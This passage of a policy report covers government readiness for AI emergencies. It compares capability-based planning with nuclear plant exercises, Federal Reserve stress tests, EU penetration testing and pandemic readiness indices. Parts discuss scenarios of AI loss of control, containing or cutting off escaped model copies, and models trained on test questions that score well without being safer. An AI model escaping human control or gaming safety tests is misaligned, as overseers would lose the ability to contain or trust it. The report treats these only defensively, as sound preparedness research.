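Coordination passes in six of the eight scenarios, so it scores 0.75. The cutoff passes in four and scores 0.5. The cutoff fails in scenario 3 because its side effects are severe, even though it would be very effective there.

A stricter "decisive-only" rule requires an effectiveness of 3. Coordination then passes only in scenario 4 and scores 0.125, while the cutoff passes in scenarios 1, 2 and 4 and scores 0.375. The ranking reverses even though the ratings are the same. A "do-no-harm" rule lowers the required effectiveness back to 2 but allows only the lowest level of side effects. Under this rule, coordination scores 0.625 and the cutoff scores zero.

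Officials can therefore debate goals separately from facts. Those who disagree about whether cutting off a model would work need to revisit the ratings. If they agree on that but disagree about how much disruption to accept, they need to choose between rules.

### What the pilot found

The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities. The research team did the rating itself, and no capability was rated more than twice. Mengesha and colleagues present the results as illustrations and say the specific ranking is tentative.

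The coordination capabilities, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilizing institutions fell to 0.04 and containing a deployed model rose to 0.32, the highest score. With 28 scenarios, those scores would correspond to about one scenario and about nine, respectively.

The authors suggest that a government could act before it settles its attitude to risk, if most rules still agree once experts have rated everything. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules overlap. Four of them accept an effectiveness of 2: the no-regret rule, the do-no-harm rule, a rule for capabilities that nothing can replace, and a version of that rule for the worst scenarios. The only rule that requires more produced a very different ranking. So the pilot supports starting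 with coordination, but it doesn't show that the choice of rule is unimportant.

The raters judged that some loss-of-control scenarios require 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitutes. If that is right, a government with half the set may have very little protection in those scenarios. Even a complete set could be unreliable, because if each of the 12 had a 90 percent chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only about 28 percent of the time. However, the raters may have counted too many capabilities as necessary, since they included those that other essential measures depended on.

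This finding is a problem for the ranking, which scores capabilities one at a time. Suppose every capability costs $10 million, a biological scenario needs three of them, and a loss-of-control scenario needs 12. A government with $60 million could complete the biological set and have half its money left. If it instead bought the six highest-scoring capabilities, it might complete neither set. Planners should therefore also compare packages of capabilities by the scenarios each would fully cover. They would have to give more weight to severe scenarios, because otherwise the comparison would always favor those that need the fewest capabilities.

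The pilot also compared the capabilities needed in each scenario with what a competent government could improvise. The gap was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for power concentration, but only 38 percent for biological threats and 36 percent for cyberattacks. This difference is plausible because health agencies and cyber teams already exist. Four capabilities were needed only in the existential scenarios: containment of computing, models, deployment and infrastructure. A government is probably most likely to neglect these four, because smaller emergencies give it little reason to build them.

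### American and British precedents

The United States tried capability-based planning on a national scale after the September 11 attacks. The Department of Homeland Security's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) began with 15 planning scenarios, such as a nerve gas attack and a major hurricane. Officials worked out the tasks each scenario might require, eventually cataloging nearly 4,800, and grouped the critical ones into 37 capabilities, such as mass evacuation and laboratory testing.

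Twelve of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. The department said the extra terrorism scenarios would compensate for the country having less experience with terrorism than with natural disasters. That is a defensible reason for practicing responses to terrorism more often, but the mix of scenarios also affects which capabilities look important.

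The list was less skewed toward terrorism than the number of terrorism scenarios suggests. *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that 30 of the 36 capabilities in an earlier draft, such as search and rescue, were useful for both terrorist attacks and other disasters. The bias was strongest in prevention, where every capability concerned terrorism. A list for AI could be skewed in the same way. Scenarios that mostly involve human attackers would probably still produce good plans for protecting hospitals, but they would be a poor guide to detecting a model that acts without instructions.

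By law and presidential directive, federal grants had the same emphasis on terrorism, and local officials told GAO this emphasis was too heavy. They looked for equipment they could also use in ordinary emergencies. GAO also found it hard to tell what the grants had achieved, because there were no basic, comparable standards for how well responders should perform.

The 2007 list partly addressed this by attaching suggested times to some tasks. Officials should notify people within 15 minutes of an order to shelter in place, and complete an evacuation within 72 hours of the order if there was advance warning. The AI study has nothing this specific. "Contain a deployed model" would be much more useful with a time limit, since a government that needs a week to do it effectively lacks the capability.

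Britain's closest equivalent is the National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of how prepared the government is. According to the Cabinet Office, the 2026 review covered 23 response capabilities and was the first to have a dedicated team to challenge its findings. The government says it is acting on the results but hasn't published them.

The review measures those capabilities against planning assumptions from the NSRA, so it has some of the same omissions as that ranking. It covers consequences, such as power cuts, that AI emergencies share with other risks. But no flood or storm requires the government to find and switch off an unauthorized copy of a model, so that capability could be missing without anyone noticing unless somebody adds an AI scenario. Mengesha and colleagues recommend adding one and point out that no British body is responsible for working out which AI capabilities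 departments need.

The British ranking may also become more flexible. Before COVID-19, Britain relied heavily on a single influenza scenario. The Cabinet Office is now reviewing the NSRA's method, partly to consider several scenarios for each risk, and plans to apply the lessons from 2027.

Governments can combine the two approaches. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* combines ratings of likelihood and impact with capability-based planning. A similar mix would suit AI. Likelihood estimates could guide spending on familiar cyberattacks, where officials have records of past incidents, while a broad set of scenarios could guide preparation for loss of control.

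### Guesswork, bias and missing costs

The ratings are partly guesswork, because no government has used most of these capabilities in a real AI emergency. More raters would help, but a full table of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 cells, and with five judgments per cell, each rater would have to make 9,100. Mengesha and colleagues suggest giving each expert part of the table, with some overlap, and measuring how often experts agree. One person would argue the case in words and another would turn the argument into a score, so that differences in scores reflect real disagreement rather than different readings of the scale. Mengesha and colleagues also tried using language models as scorers, but say the models need to be checked against experts first.

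However, experts can agree and still be wrong. A government can check the "deployable" rating by trying out the capability. If officials believe they could get a cloud company to isolate a set of machines within two hours, they can arrange a test and time it.

The choice of scenarios is harder to defend, because it affects every score. Each scenario counts equally, so using four classes gives power concentration the same influence as cyberattacks. Theft of model weights has no class of its own. The set also leans toward rapid AI progress. The authors compared it with five possible worlds for 2030 published by the British government, and only 14 percent of the scenarios fitted the slowest one. Stating the features openly lets critics see such choices but doesn't correct them. A better check would be for another team to choose different classes and features and see which capabilities still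 rank near the top.

Another objection is that ignoring likelihood wastes money on far-fetched emergencies. Weighting scenarios by likelihood would bring back the forecasts the method is meant to avoid, but sometimes the weights make no difference. In the invented example, the cutoff passes the no-regret rule only in scenarios where coordination also passes, so coordination scores at least as high whatever likelihoods a planner assigns. Officials could check for this first and argue about forecasts only where the answer depends on them.

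The lack of cost estimates is the most serious gap for anyone writing a budget. The side-effects scale gives the lowest score to anything that requires only money and effort, so a list of phone numbers and a billion-dollar monitoring system can get the same score. The American planners had a similar problem, because their definition of capability-based planning included limited resources, but the groups that set the target levels were told not to let current resources limit their thinking. For AI, planners could add a rough cost and preparation time to each capability, even if they can only distinguish millions from billions and weeks from years.

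A government can make some choices before it has better ratings. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking the government's working contacts with developers, suppliers and allied regulators. Both steps are cheap enough that the pilot's weak evidence justifies them. The decision is harder for containment, which may cost far more and take years to build. A government that waits for a full set of expert ratings could start too late. A sensible compromise is to fund the slow preparatory work now, such as drafting legal powers and agreeing on technical procedures with cloud companies, and to postpone the most expensive systems until more experts have rated them.

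## How regulators test nuclear plants and banks

American regulators have tested the emergency plans of nuclear plants since 1980 and the finances of large banks since 2009. In both industries an outside authority grades the results, and a company that does badly can face limits on its business or, for a nuclear plant, a shutdown. A graded test is better evidence of readiness than an expert's guess about what a government could do. The European Union has added a test in which hired testers attack financial companies' live computer systems under official supervision.

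### Three Mile Island and the rules that followed

On March 28, 1979, a cooling failure at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, melted part of a reactor's core. The operators took nearly three hours to declare an emergency. Two days later, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, misread a radiation measurement and advised the state to evacuate, but the NRC's chairman withdrew the advice. The governor eventually advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people living within 15 miles left.

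Little radiation escaped, so the confusion did limited harm. But the plant, the state and the NRC had no shared way of deciding how serious the accident was or who should tell the public. Until then, an operator could get a license without showing that anyone outside the plant had a workable emergency plan.

In December 1979 President Carter gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) the lead on emergency planning outside the plants. The next August, new licensing rules in NRC's *Emergency Planning* (1980) required nuclear plants to submit emergency plans, to assure that protective measures "can and will" be taken.

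### Plans, zones and deadlines

Under eCFR's *§ 50.47 Emergency plans*, the current federal rule, the NRC still can't issue a first operating license for a large reactor unless it is reasonably confident that the right steps to protect people "can and will be taken" if radiation escapes. The plans must meet 16 standards, which include enough trained staff on every shift, a way to warn the public, medical care for contaminated people, regular exercises, and correction of any deficiencies they reveal.

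Planning covers two zones. Within about 10 miles of the plant, people could be exposed directly to a radioactive plume, so officials plan to evacuate or shelter them. Within about 50 miles, the main concern is contaminated food and water. The rule lets planners adjust both zones for roads, terrain and population.

| | Before an emergency | During one |
|---|---|---|
| Plant operator | Writes the on-site plan, trains staff, estimates evacuation times | Classifies the emergency, notifies officials, recommends protective measures |
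| State and local governments | Write the off-site plans and take part in exercises | Decide whether to evacuate or shelter people, and warn them |
| FEMA | Reviews the off-site plans and grades the off-site part of exercises | Supports state and local governments |
| NRC | Judges the on-site plan and decides on the license | Monitors the plant and advises |

The NRC makes the final decision, but in a licensing case it presumes that FEMA's finding is right unless somebody shows otherwise. The NRC specializes in reactors, and this presumption keeps it from having to judge matters such as whether a county has enough buses for an evacuation.

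CustomsMobile's *Appendix E to Part 50*, a copy of the NRC's detailed requirements, sets out four classes of emergency, from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency". The operator must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of instruments passing a danger threshold, and can't treat that time as a grace period for repairing the plant and avoiding a declaration. The operator must then be able to notify state and local officials within another 15 minutes. If the situation is urgent, the alert system should reach essentially everyone in the 10-mile zone about 15 minutes after that, or 45 minutes after the threshold was passed.

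The state AI laws give a developer 72 hours or 15 days for most reports. A nuclear operator can act much faster, partly because its thresholds for acting are instrument readings, such as the pressure inside the containment building, whereas an AI developer has no comparable gauge for loss of control. The nuclear operator agrees on the thresholds beforehand with state and local officials, and the NRC approves them.

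State and local governments take part in off-site planning voluntarily, but those that do must follow the program's rules, according to PolicyRisk's *FEMA Asks for Input on Nuke Disaster Planning Paperwork Burdens*. A county can therefore threaten a plant's license by refusing to plan. Suffolk County, New York, did this to the Shoreham plant in the 1980s, arguing that Long Island could not be evacuated safely. In 1987 the NRC changed its rule so that an operator could submit its own plan in such cases, and the NRC would presume that officials would generally follow it in a real emergency. Shoreham's owner got a full-power license in 1989, but it had already agreed to close the plant, which had cost about $6 billion and never ran commercially.

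### What happens when an exercise goes badly

A nuclear plant holds a full exercise with state and local authorities before it starts operating at full power, and usually every two years after that. Controllers feed the operators data from a simulated accident. NRC inspectors watch the plant's staff while FEMA evaluators watch everyone else. The evaluators might check whether a county official can draft a correct warning or a school bus driver knows the route. FEMA's *REP Program Manual* is the main guide for the officials who run the program.

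FEMA sorts off-site failures by seriousness. A Level 1 finding, which older documents call a deficiency, is a failure that could lead FEMA to conclude that officials can't adequately protect the public. An example could be a county where nobody can operate the warning system. A Level 2 finding is a problem that wouldn't endanger the public by itself, such as a form with a missing entry. The authorities normally have to correct a Level 1 finding within about 120 days, often by repeating the failed part in front of evaluators. They can usually correct a Level 2 finding at the next regular exercise.

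A county's poor test result can lead to action against the nuclear plant. CustomsMobile's *Memorandum of Understanding Between NRC and FEMA Relating to Radiological Emergency Planning* covers the correction of deficiencies and links FEMA's withdrawal of its approval to NRC enforcement. If the NRC finds that the public no longer has adequate protection and nobody fixes the problem within four months, it must decide whether to shut the reactor down or take other action. The operator can argue that the weakness isn't significant at its plant or that temporary measures compensate for it. The risk of a shutdown gives the operator a strong reason to help the county fix deficiencies, for example by helping it buy radios.

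The NRC has also long tracked how often a plant's own staff classify an emergency, notify officials and recommend protective measures correctly and on time, in both drills and real events. A score under 90 percent over two years brings extra inspections, so a plant faces consequences for a mediocre record well before anyone considers a shutdown. But the operator runs most of the drills itself, and the threat of inspections gives it a reason to keep them easy.

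Under another part of the federal rules in eCFR, FEMA charges the plants for developing scenarios, evaluating exercises and conducting any repeat exercise on which a license depends. The plants can't choose their evaluator, whereas Illinois will let AI developers hire their own auditors, which is a weaker arrangement even with a ban on paying for a particular result.

### Rehearsed drills and real evacuations

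Participants know the date of a major nuclear exercise months ahead. State officials and FEMA agree beforehand which actions people will carry out and which they will only simulate. Participants may therefore rehearse shortly before the exercise and do much better than they would without warning. The NRC partly addresses this problem by requiring operators to vary their scenarios so that staff can't anticipate what will happen. Some scenarios now include an armed attack, and some end without a large release of radiation.

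Residents don't have to take part, so the exercises can't show how they would behave. James Lee Witt, a former head of FEMA, led a 2003 review of emergency plans around Indian Point, a plant north of New York City. It found that exercises were of limited use in identifying weaknesses, and that the plans relied on people following official instructions instead of their own judgment. The large number of people who left the area around Three Mile Island supports that criticism. FEMA still approved the Indian Point plans a few months later.

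The zones have a similar weakness. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the NRC advised Americans in Japan to stay at least 50 miles from the plant, five times the radius in which American counties plan to evacuate people. The NRC reasonably regards the 10-mile zone as a base from which officials can expand a response, but an exercise that always ends at 10 miles gives little evidence that they could do so.

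Most drills also test local officials harder than federal ones. A strategic review of FEMA's program, published in the Federal Register (1998), recommended that federal agencies participate more and that FEMA lead the planning of their part. AI exercises could easily have the same gap if the government grades developers without testing whether its own officials respond.

Announced drills can still show whether people know their jobs, whether equipment works, and whether the operator and the county understand each other's messages. All three went wrong in some form at Three Mile Island in 1979. Drills are poor at predicting how quickly frightened residents would leave. No American reactor has had a general emergency since 1979, so nobody can compare exercise scores with performance in a real one.

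### A lighter rule for small reactors

The 16 standards suit large reactors cooled by ordinary water. Many newer designs are smaller, and their developers expect accidents to unfold more slowly and release less radiation. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) created an alternative to the standards for these designs, partly so that each operator wouldn't have to request exemptions from rules written for large reactors. The NRC estimated net savings of about $8 million to $15 million.

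The newer rule focuses on performance. eCFR's *§ 50.160 Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors, non-light-water reactors* requires the operator to demonstrate, in drills or exercises, functions such as classifying an accident, communicating, and measuring a release. The operator must have a list of performance objectives at the start of each quarter and keep two years of results. It must also hold an initial exercise in the two years before it gets an operating license or, if it has a combined license, before it loads fuel.

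Less hazardous plants have smaller evacuation zones. The zone covers the area where an accident could give someone a radiation dose above 1 rem within four days and where people would need prompt protection. One rem is a little more than one and a half times the average American's yearly dose. If the zone ends at the plant's fence, neither the usual standards for off-site plans nor FEMA's review of those plans applies.

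This is a sensible way to avoid making a county plan an evacuation for a harmless reactor, but it depends heavily on the dose estimate. If the operator underestimates the release, there is no off-site plan to compensate for the error. In July 2026 the NRC nevertheless proposed opening the performance-based rule to all reactors, including large ones, and giving operators more flexibility over pre-opening exercises and public alert systems, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the wider package would remove "unnecessary conservatism" (NRC, 2026). The agency was aiming for a final version around the end of the year or early 2027. In late October it finalized a different change, on using test data from government reactor projects, which gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, describes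 as the first major rule completed under the same presidential order.

### The Federal Reserve's stress test

Bank regulators test a bank's finances rather than its staff. A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for its shareholders after it paid its debts, and losses reduce this capital before they affect creditors. Regulators compare capital with risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. A mortgage might count for half its value and a US government bond for nothing.

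The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, ran its first stress test of large banks in 2009, during the financial crisis. It examined 19 banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Publishing the results helped calm investors, but the government had also promised to supply capital to banks that couldn't raise it elsewhere. Without that promise, publication might have started a run on the weakest banks. A law passed the next year made the tests a permanent requirement.

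To test banks, the Fed designs a hypothetical recession, then uses its own models and data from the banks to estimate their losses and income over about two years. The largest banks take the test every year, while most banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets take it only in even-numbered years. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10 percent, house prices fall 30 percent and share prices fall 58 percent. The Fed says the scenario is not a forecast (Federal Reserve, 2026).

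In the 2026 test's imaginary recession, the 32 banks lost a combined total of nearly $708 billion, but all stayed above the required minimum capital ratio of 4.5 percent. Their combined ratio fell from 12.8 percent before the recession to 11.2 percent at its lowest point (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The fall of 1.6 percentage points was smaller than in other recent years, but the banks had not necessarily become safer by the same amount. Interest rates fell less in the 2026 scenario than in the previous one, which helped banks earn more from lending. The Fed attributes 0.5 points of the improvement to higher net interest income, a result of both the scenario and the banks' recent growth. Without that change, the drop would have been about 2.1 points, larger than the 1.8 points in 2025, though the comparison isn't exact because only 22 banks took the 2025 test. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks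 pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributes the mild result to the scenario's design and finds no improvement in the banks' loan quality.

### From a test result to a capital requirement

Here is an invented bank with $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. In the test it loses $9 billion and earns $4 billion. Ignoring tax, and assuming that its assets don't change, its ratio at the lowest point is:

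(12 − 9 + 4) ÷ 100 = 7%

The bank started at 12 percent, so its ratio fell by 5 points. The Fed adds the dividends that the bank plans to pay over a year, say $0.5 billion or another 0.5 points. The total, 5.5 percent, is the bank's stress capital buffer. Particle News' *Fed sets final bank by bank capital requirements effective Oct 1* lists the parts of the full requirement, which are a 4.5 percent minimum, a buffer of at least 2.5 percent and a surcharge for the largest banks:

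required capital = 4.5% + 5.5% = 10%

This bank has $2 billion more capital than it needs. If it were large enough to have a 1.5 percent surcharge, it would need 11.5 percent and have only $0.5 billion to spare. A bank that falls below its requirement can stay open, but it faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses, which become stricter as the shortfall grows. This penalty is mild enough for the Fed to use, whereas an NRC order to shut a reactor would remove a region's power supply.

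Passing means very little in this system. The invented bank passed easily, with a ratio of 7 percent against a minimum of 4.5 percent, but the test more than doubled the capital it had to hold above that minimum. If a bank's ratio falls only 1.6 points, its buffer is the 2.5 percent floor unless planned dividends add more than 0.9 points.

The stress test is the country's most developed readiness test, but its 2026 results did not change banks' capital buffers. In February 2026 the Fed's board voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027 while it reconsidered its models. Fed governor Michael Barr dissented, objecting in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026) that the freeze left banks with "outdated" buffers. He preferred to update them based on the banks' latest risks.

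### Sharing the questions beforehand

The freeze was part of a larger dispute over how much banks should know before a test. Groups representing large banks sued the Fed in December 2024 to get more information about the models and more say in them. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed voted 6–1 on September 30, 2026, to seek public comment on the scenarios every year and to average each bank's results over two years. The public can also comment on major changes to the models. According to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the Fed expects the reforms to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

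The banks' objection to secrecy is fair, because a test result can force a bank to hold billions of dollars, and outsiders can't find mistakes in a model that nobody outside the Fed has seen. Governor Barr, who cast the only vote against the disclosure proposals, worries that banks would game the tests, since a bank that knows the model can buy assets whose risks the model underestimates. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he warned that disclosure would produce overly optimistic results and "illusory comfort".

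Averaging also delays the response to new danger. If a bank's ratio falls by 3 points in one test and 7 points in the next, the old method would set its buffer at 7 percent before dividends are added. Averaging would set it at 5 percent, so a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would hold $2 billion less capital after the more severe result. After a mild test that followed a severe one, the bank would hold more than under the old method. Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), whose subtitle says that averaging reduces volatility, "not fragility", reports that the change begins with the 2028 tests.

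Barr has suggested loosening the link between test results and capital requirements, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Supervisors could then use harsher and stranger scenarios without having to defend every number as the basis of a legal requirement, but banks might find the results easier to ignore. Using one stable test to set requirements and several less predictable ones to look for surprises seems better than relying on either kind alone.

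### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and a capital ratio of about 12 percent, the same as the invented bank's. It failed on March 10, 2023.

The bank had taken huge deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds. These bonds carried little risk of default but lost value when interest rates rose. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth about $76 per $100 of face value once similar new bonds pay 4.5 percent. By the end of 2022, the bank had about $15 billion in unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. These losses exceeded its regulatory capital, but accounting rules let the bank leave them out of its capital ratio.

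On March 8 the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for about $100 billion more by the following morning. More than 90% of the deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so customers risked losing money if the bank failed.

The Fed's stress test didn't cover Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had grown past $100 billion in assets in 2021, but under rules the Fed relaxed in 2019, its first test would have come in 2024. Including it earlier probably wouldn't have helped much, because the main scenario in 2022 was a deep recession with very low interest rates, in which the bank's bonds would have gained value. The test also measures whether losses use up a bank's capital over about two years, and Silicon Valley Bank ran out of cash in two days.

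When Silicon Valley Bank's own model showed too much risk from rising interest rates, managers changed the model's assumptions to make the risk appear smaller, according to a Fed review led by Michael Barr after the bank failed. This can happen when a company designs its own tests, as AI developers largely do in their safety frameworks. Fed examiners had 31 open findings against the bank when it failed, about three times the usual number for similar banks, but they moved too slowly to force it to change.

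The Fed has since explored other emergencies, including one in 2024 with higher interest rates and rapid changes in deposits. That exercise didn't affect capital requirements. In the main 2026 scenario, interest rates fall again, and the three-month rate drops to 0.1 percent. A single scenario always leaves out some dangers, and companies have the strongest reason to prepare for the ones it includes.

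Tested banks have a better record in ordinary recessions. The largest ones kept lending through the 2020 downturn with capital well above the minimum. But enormous government support kept many of their customers solvent, so it is hard to say how accurate the tests were.

### Hired attackers under EU law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, addresses a danger much closer to model theft. It requires selected financial companies to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which skilled testers imitate real attackers against each company's live systems. Testing a copy would be safer, but the copy might lack the forgotten account or badly configured server that lets an intruder into the original.

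Financial authorities choose companies for this testing based on factors such as their importance to the financial system and how advanced their technology is. Each selected company normally has a test at least every three years, though its authority can require tests more or less often. The test covers several or all of the company's critical functions, such as payments, and may include systems run by an outside supplier. The authority approves the scope, so the company can't decide on its own to leave out its weakest system.

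Before the attack begins, specialists study which groups might target the company and how those groups operate. The testers base their scenarios on this research and then have at least 12 weeks to try them. A small control team inside the company knows about the test and can stop it if it threatens to cause real damage. The security staff who are supposed to detect intruders aren't told, so the test is much less predictable than a nuclear exercise whose date everyone knows in advance.

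Afterward, the testers and defenders review the attack together, including what the defenders missed. The company then writes a plan for fixing the weaknesses and gives the authority a summary of the findings and the plan. If the test followed the rules, the authority issues an attestation, which other EU countries can recognize. A company can receive one even if the testers broke in, since good testers may beat even strong defenses. Authorities can penalize companies that don't meet their duties under DORA, but being broken into during the test isn't itself an offense.

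The largest banks must use outside testers. Other companies may use their own staff if the authority approves, but must use outside testers for every third test. The detailed findings stay confidential because they would help a real attacker. This is reasonable for security testing, but customers can't use the results to compare banks as they can after a stress test.

The same method would suit AI developers. Testers could try to copy a harmless marked file from the system that holds a model's weights, and the developer would have to detect and stop them. But the result would only be evidence about attackers as skilled as the testers. A small team working for three months is much closer to the cybercrime groups at RAND's SL3 than to the state agencies at SL5.

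### What could work for AI developers

The proposals for resident government auditors and automatic cutoffs are already based on nuclear safety practices. The way regulators test readiness is at least as useful, and much of it could also apply to AI.

The most important part of a test is the consequence for failing it. Under current US law, a developer that did badly on a test of its emergency plan or security wouldn't lose permission to train or release models. Licensing would change that, but revoking a license might be too drastic to use, since officials would hesitate to close a company that hospitals depend on. Bank rules are a better model because they impose automatic restrictions that tighten as the problem gets worse. For example, a developer whose defenses failed could have to keep the weights of its next model in a single building until it passed a repeat test. It could stay in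 business but would have a strong reason to fix the problem quickly.

Independent grading could also work for AI with little change. A public agency could assign evaluators and charge the developer, as FEMA does with nuclear plants. The agency would have serious difficulty hiring staff who understand frontier models, because the companies they evaluate can pay far more.

Developers shouldn't write their own test scenarios, but if an authority used a single official scenario, companies would soon be prepared for little else. The authority could publish the general types of emergency and change the details for each test. Keeping those details secret matters even more for AI than for banking, because a bank has to rearrange its assets to exploit a known test, while a model trained on the questions may answer them well without being any safer.

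Publishing test results needs more caution. Regulators could promptly disclose whether a developer took a test, what kind of attacker it faced and whether it has fixed the main problems, while keeping the technical findings secret. The 2009 bank stress tests suggest that before officials announce a developer's failure, they should also know how they will help it. Otherwise, the announcement may show thieves which developer to target.

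Other parts of these systems depend on knowledge that nobody has about AI. Engineers can estimate how much radiation would escape, how far the wind would carry it and what dose would harm people, and they can turn those estimates into instrument readings and a 10-mile zone. There is no agreed unit for how far an AI model has escaped human control. Bank models use decades of data on how many borrowers default in a recession. An equivalent model of AI catastrophes would have almost no data on relevant losses, so a single score to one decimal place would look much more reliable than it was.

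A reactor also stays in one place, so officials know which roads lead away from it and whom to call, whereas a copied model can run wherever there are suitable chips. Even a developer's own systems change so quickly that an exercise every two years or a security test every three would miss several generations of models. Developers would need a new test whenever they made a major change to a model's abilities or to the place where they store its weights.

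These differences matter less for theft than for loss of control. Before a theft, the weights are in known buildings controlled by a known company, and defenders have long experience with intruders. Regulators can't yet meaningfully test the whole response to a loss of control, but they can time parts of it. An evaluator could place a harmless marked program on rented machines, call the cloud company without warning at 2 a.m., and record how long it takes an authorized person to find the program and cut it off.

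## How pandemic readiness was scored, and what COVID-19 showed

Public health officials can compare their readiness scores with what happened in the COVID-19 pandemic, whereas nuclear exercise scores cannot be checked against a recent American emergency. By the end of 2019, countries had been scoring their own readiness for years, and a new index had just ranked 195 of them. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, but both did worse than most rich countries in the pandemic's first months.

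### Self-reports, visiting experts and a ranking

The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement on detecting and reporting outbreaks that could cross borders. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the current version in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. Each country must build minimum "core capacities", such as laboratories and disease surveillance, and evaluate itself every year. Most countries missed the first deadline for having these capacities, in June 2012, and faced no penalty.

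Self-evaluation lets a health ministry grade its own work. Countries were also slow to take part, according to *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control in International Health Regulations*, so in 2016 WHO added the Joint External Evaluation (JEE). A country volunteers for a JEE, and outside experts help score it from 1 to 5 on indicators in 19 areas. A score of 4 means the country has demonstrated the capacity. *Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation* covers 55 countries and 48 indicators, and the median score was below 4 on 43 of those indicators.

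Two American nonprofit groups, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, produced the Global Health Security (GHS) Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. They used publicly available information, so countries didn't have to volunteer to be scored. The index has 140 questions in six categories, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*. In 2019 the United States scored 83.5 out of 100 and the United Kingdom 77.9, while the average was about 40. Countries with at least 66.7 points counted as "most prepared".

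The United States came first or second in five categories but 19th in "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness, inequality and public confidence in government. Britain's lowest ranking, 26th, was also in this category, which later turned out to have the strongest link with death rates.

### The first comparisons

If readiness saves lives, countries with higher scores should have lower death rates. Early studies found no such link, or found the opposite.

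In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) ranked 36 rich countries by COVID-19 cases, deaths, tests and recoveries as of May 15, 2020, adjusted for population, and averaged the four ranks. Countries with better index rankings tended to perform worse. The United States placed 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th, while New Zealand, which had scored only 54 on the index, placed first.

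Part of that result came from poor data. Recoveries counted for a quarter of each country's COVID-19 score, but governments recorded them so differently that Britain's recorded recovery rate was 0.45 percent and New Zealand's was an impossible 124 percent. The study also did not adjust for age, though COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness*, examined how quickly 26 countries detected the virus. Air travel from China explained most of the differences, and the GHS Index and JEE scores added very little. Neither score predicted deaths per million people up to July 1, 2020, after the researchers adjusted for age. Each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10 percent higher.

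### How the choice of outcome changes the answer

A country with good laboratories and death records identifies a larger share of its COVID-19 deaths, so better preparation can make its results look worse. Many well-prepared countries also have older populations, who are more likely to die of the disease.

| | Older, better-prepared country | Younger, less-prepared country |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 65 or over | 2 million | 500,000 |
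| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 18,900 | 3,480 |
| Excess deaths | 21,000 | 17,400 |
| Deaths expected for its age structure | 28,000 | 14,500 |
| Excess deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.75 | 1.2 |

Excess deaths are deaths from all causes above the normal number, so they include COVID-19 deaths that nobody diagnosed. The expected deaths in the fourth row are based on the assumption that the disease kills 1 percent of people aged 65 or over and 0.1 percent of everyone else. The older country did more than five times as badly as the younger one on reported deaths, slightly worse on excess deaths, and considerably better after adjustment for age.

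Real data show the same pattern. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compares GHS Index scores with three measures of deaths, each counted 300 days after a country's first reported case. For each 10 percent increase in the score, reported death rates were 3 percent higher, but death rates corrected for missing deaths were 7 percent lower, and those also adjusted for age were 10 percent lower. Only the last figure was close to statistical significance.

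The result also depends on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, examined 20 European countries. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. By the end of 2020 there was no link, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates, with a correlation of −0.55. A likely reason is that early deaths depended heavily on where the virus arrived first, while later ones depended more on what governments did.

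Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) present the best-known evidence in the index's favor in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They calculated a ratio like the one in the invented example for 183 countries, using American death rates as the reference. Before the age adjustment, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11, which is weak and in the wrong direction, since higher scores went with slightly more deaths. The adjustment improved the correlation to −0.39, but the index still accounted for only about 15 percent of the differences between countries.

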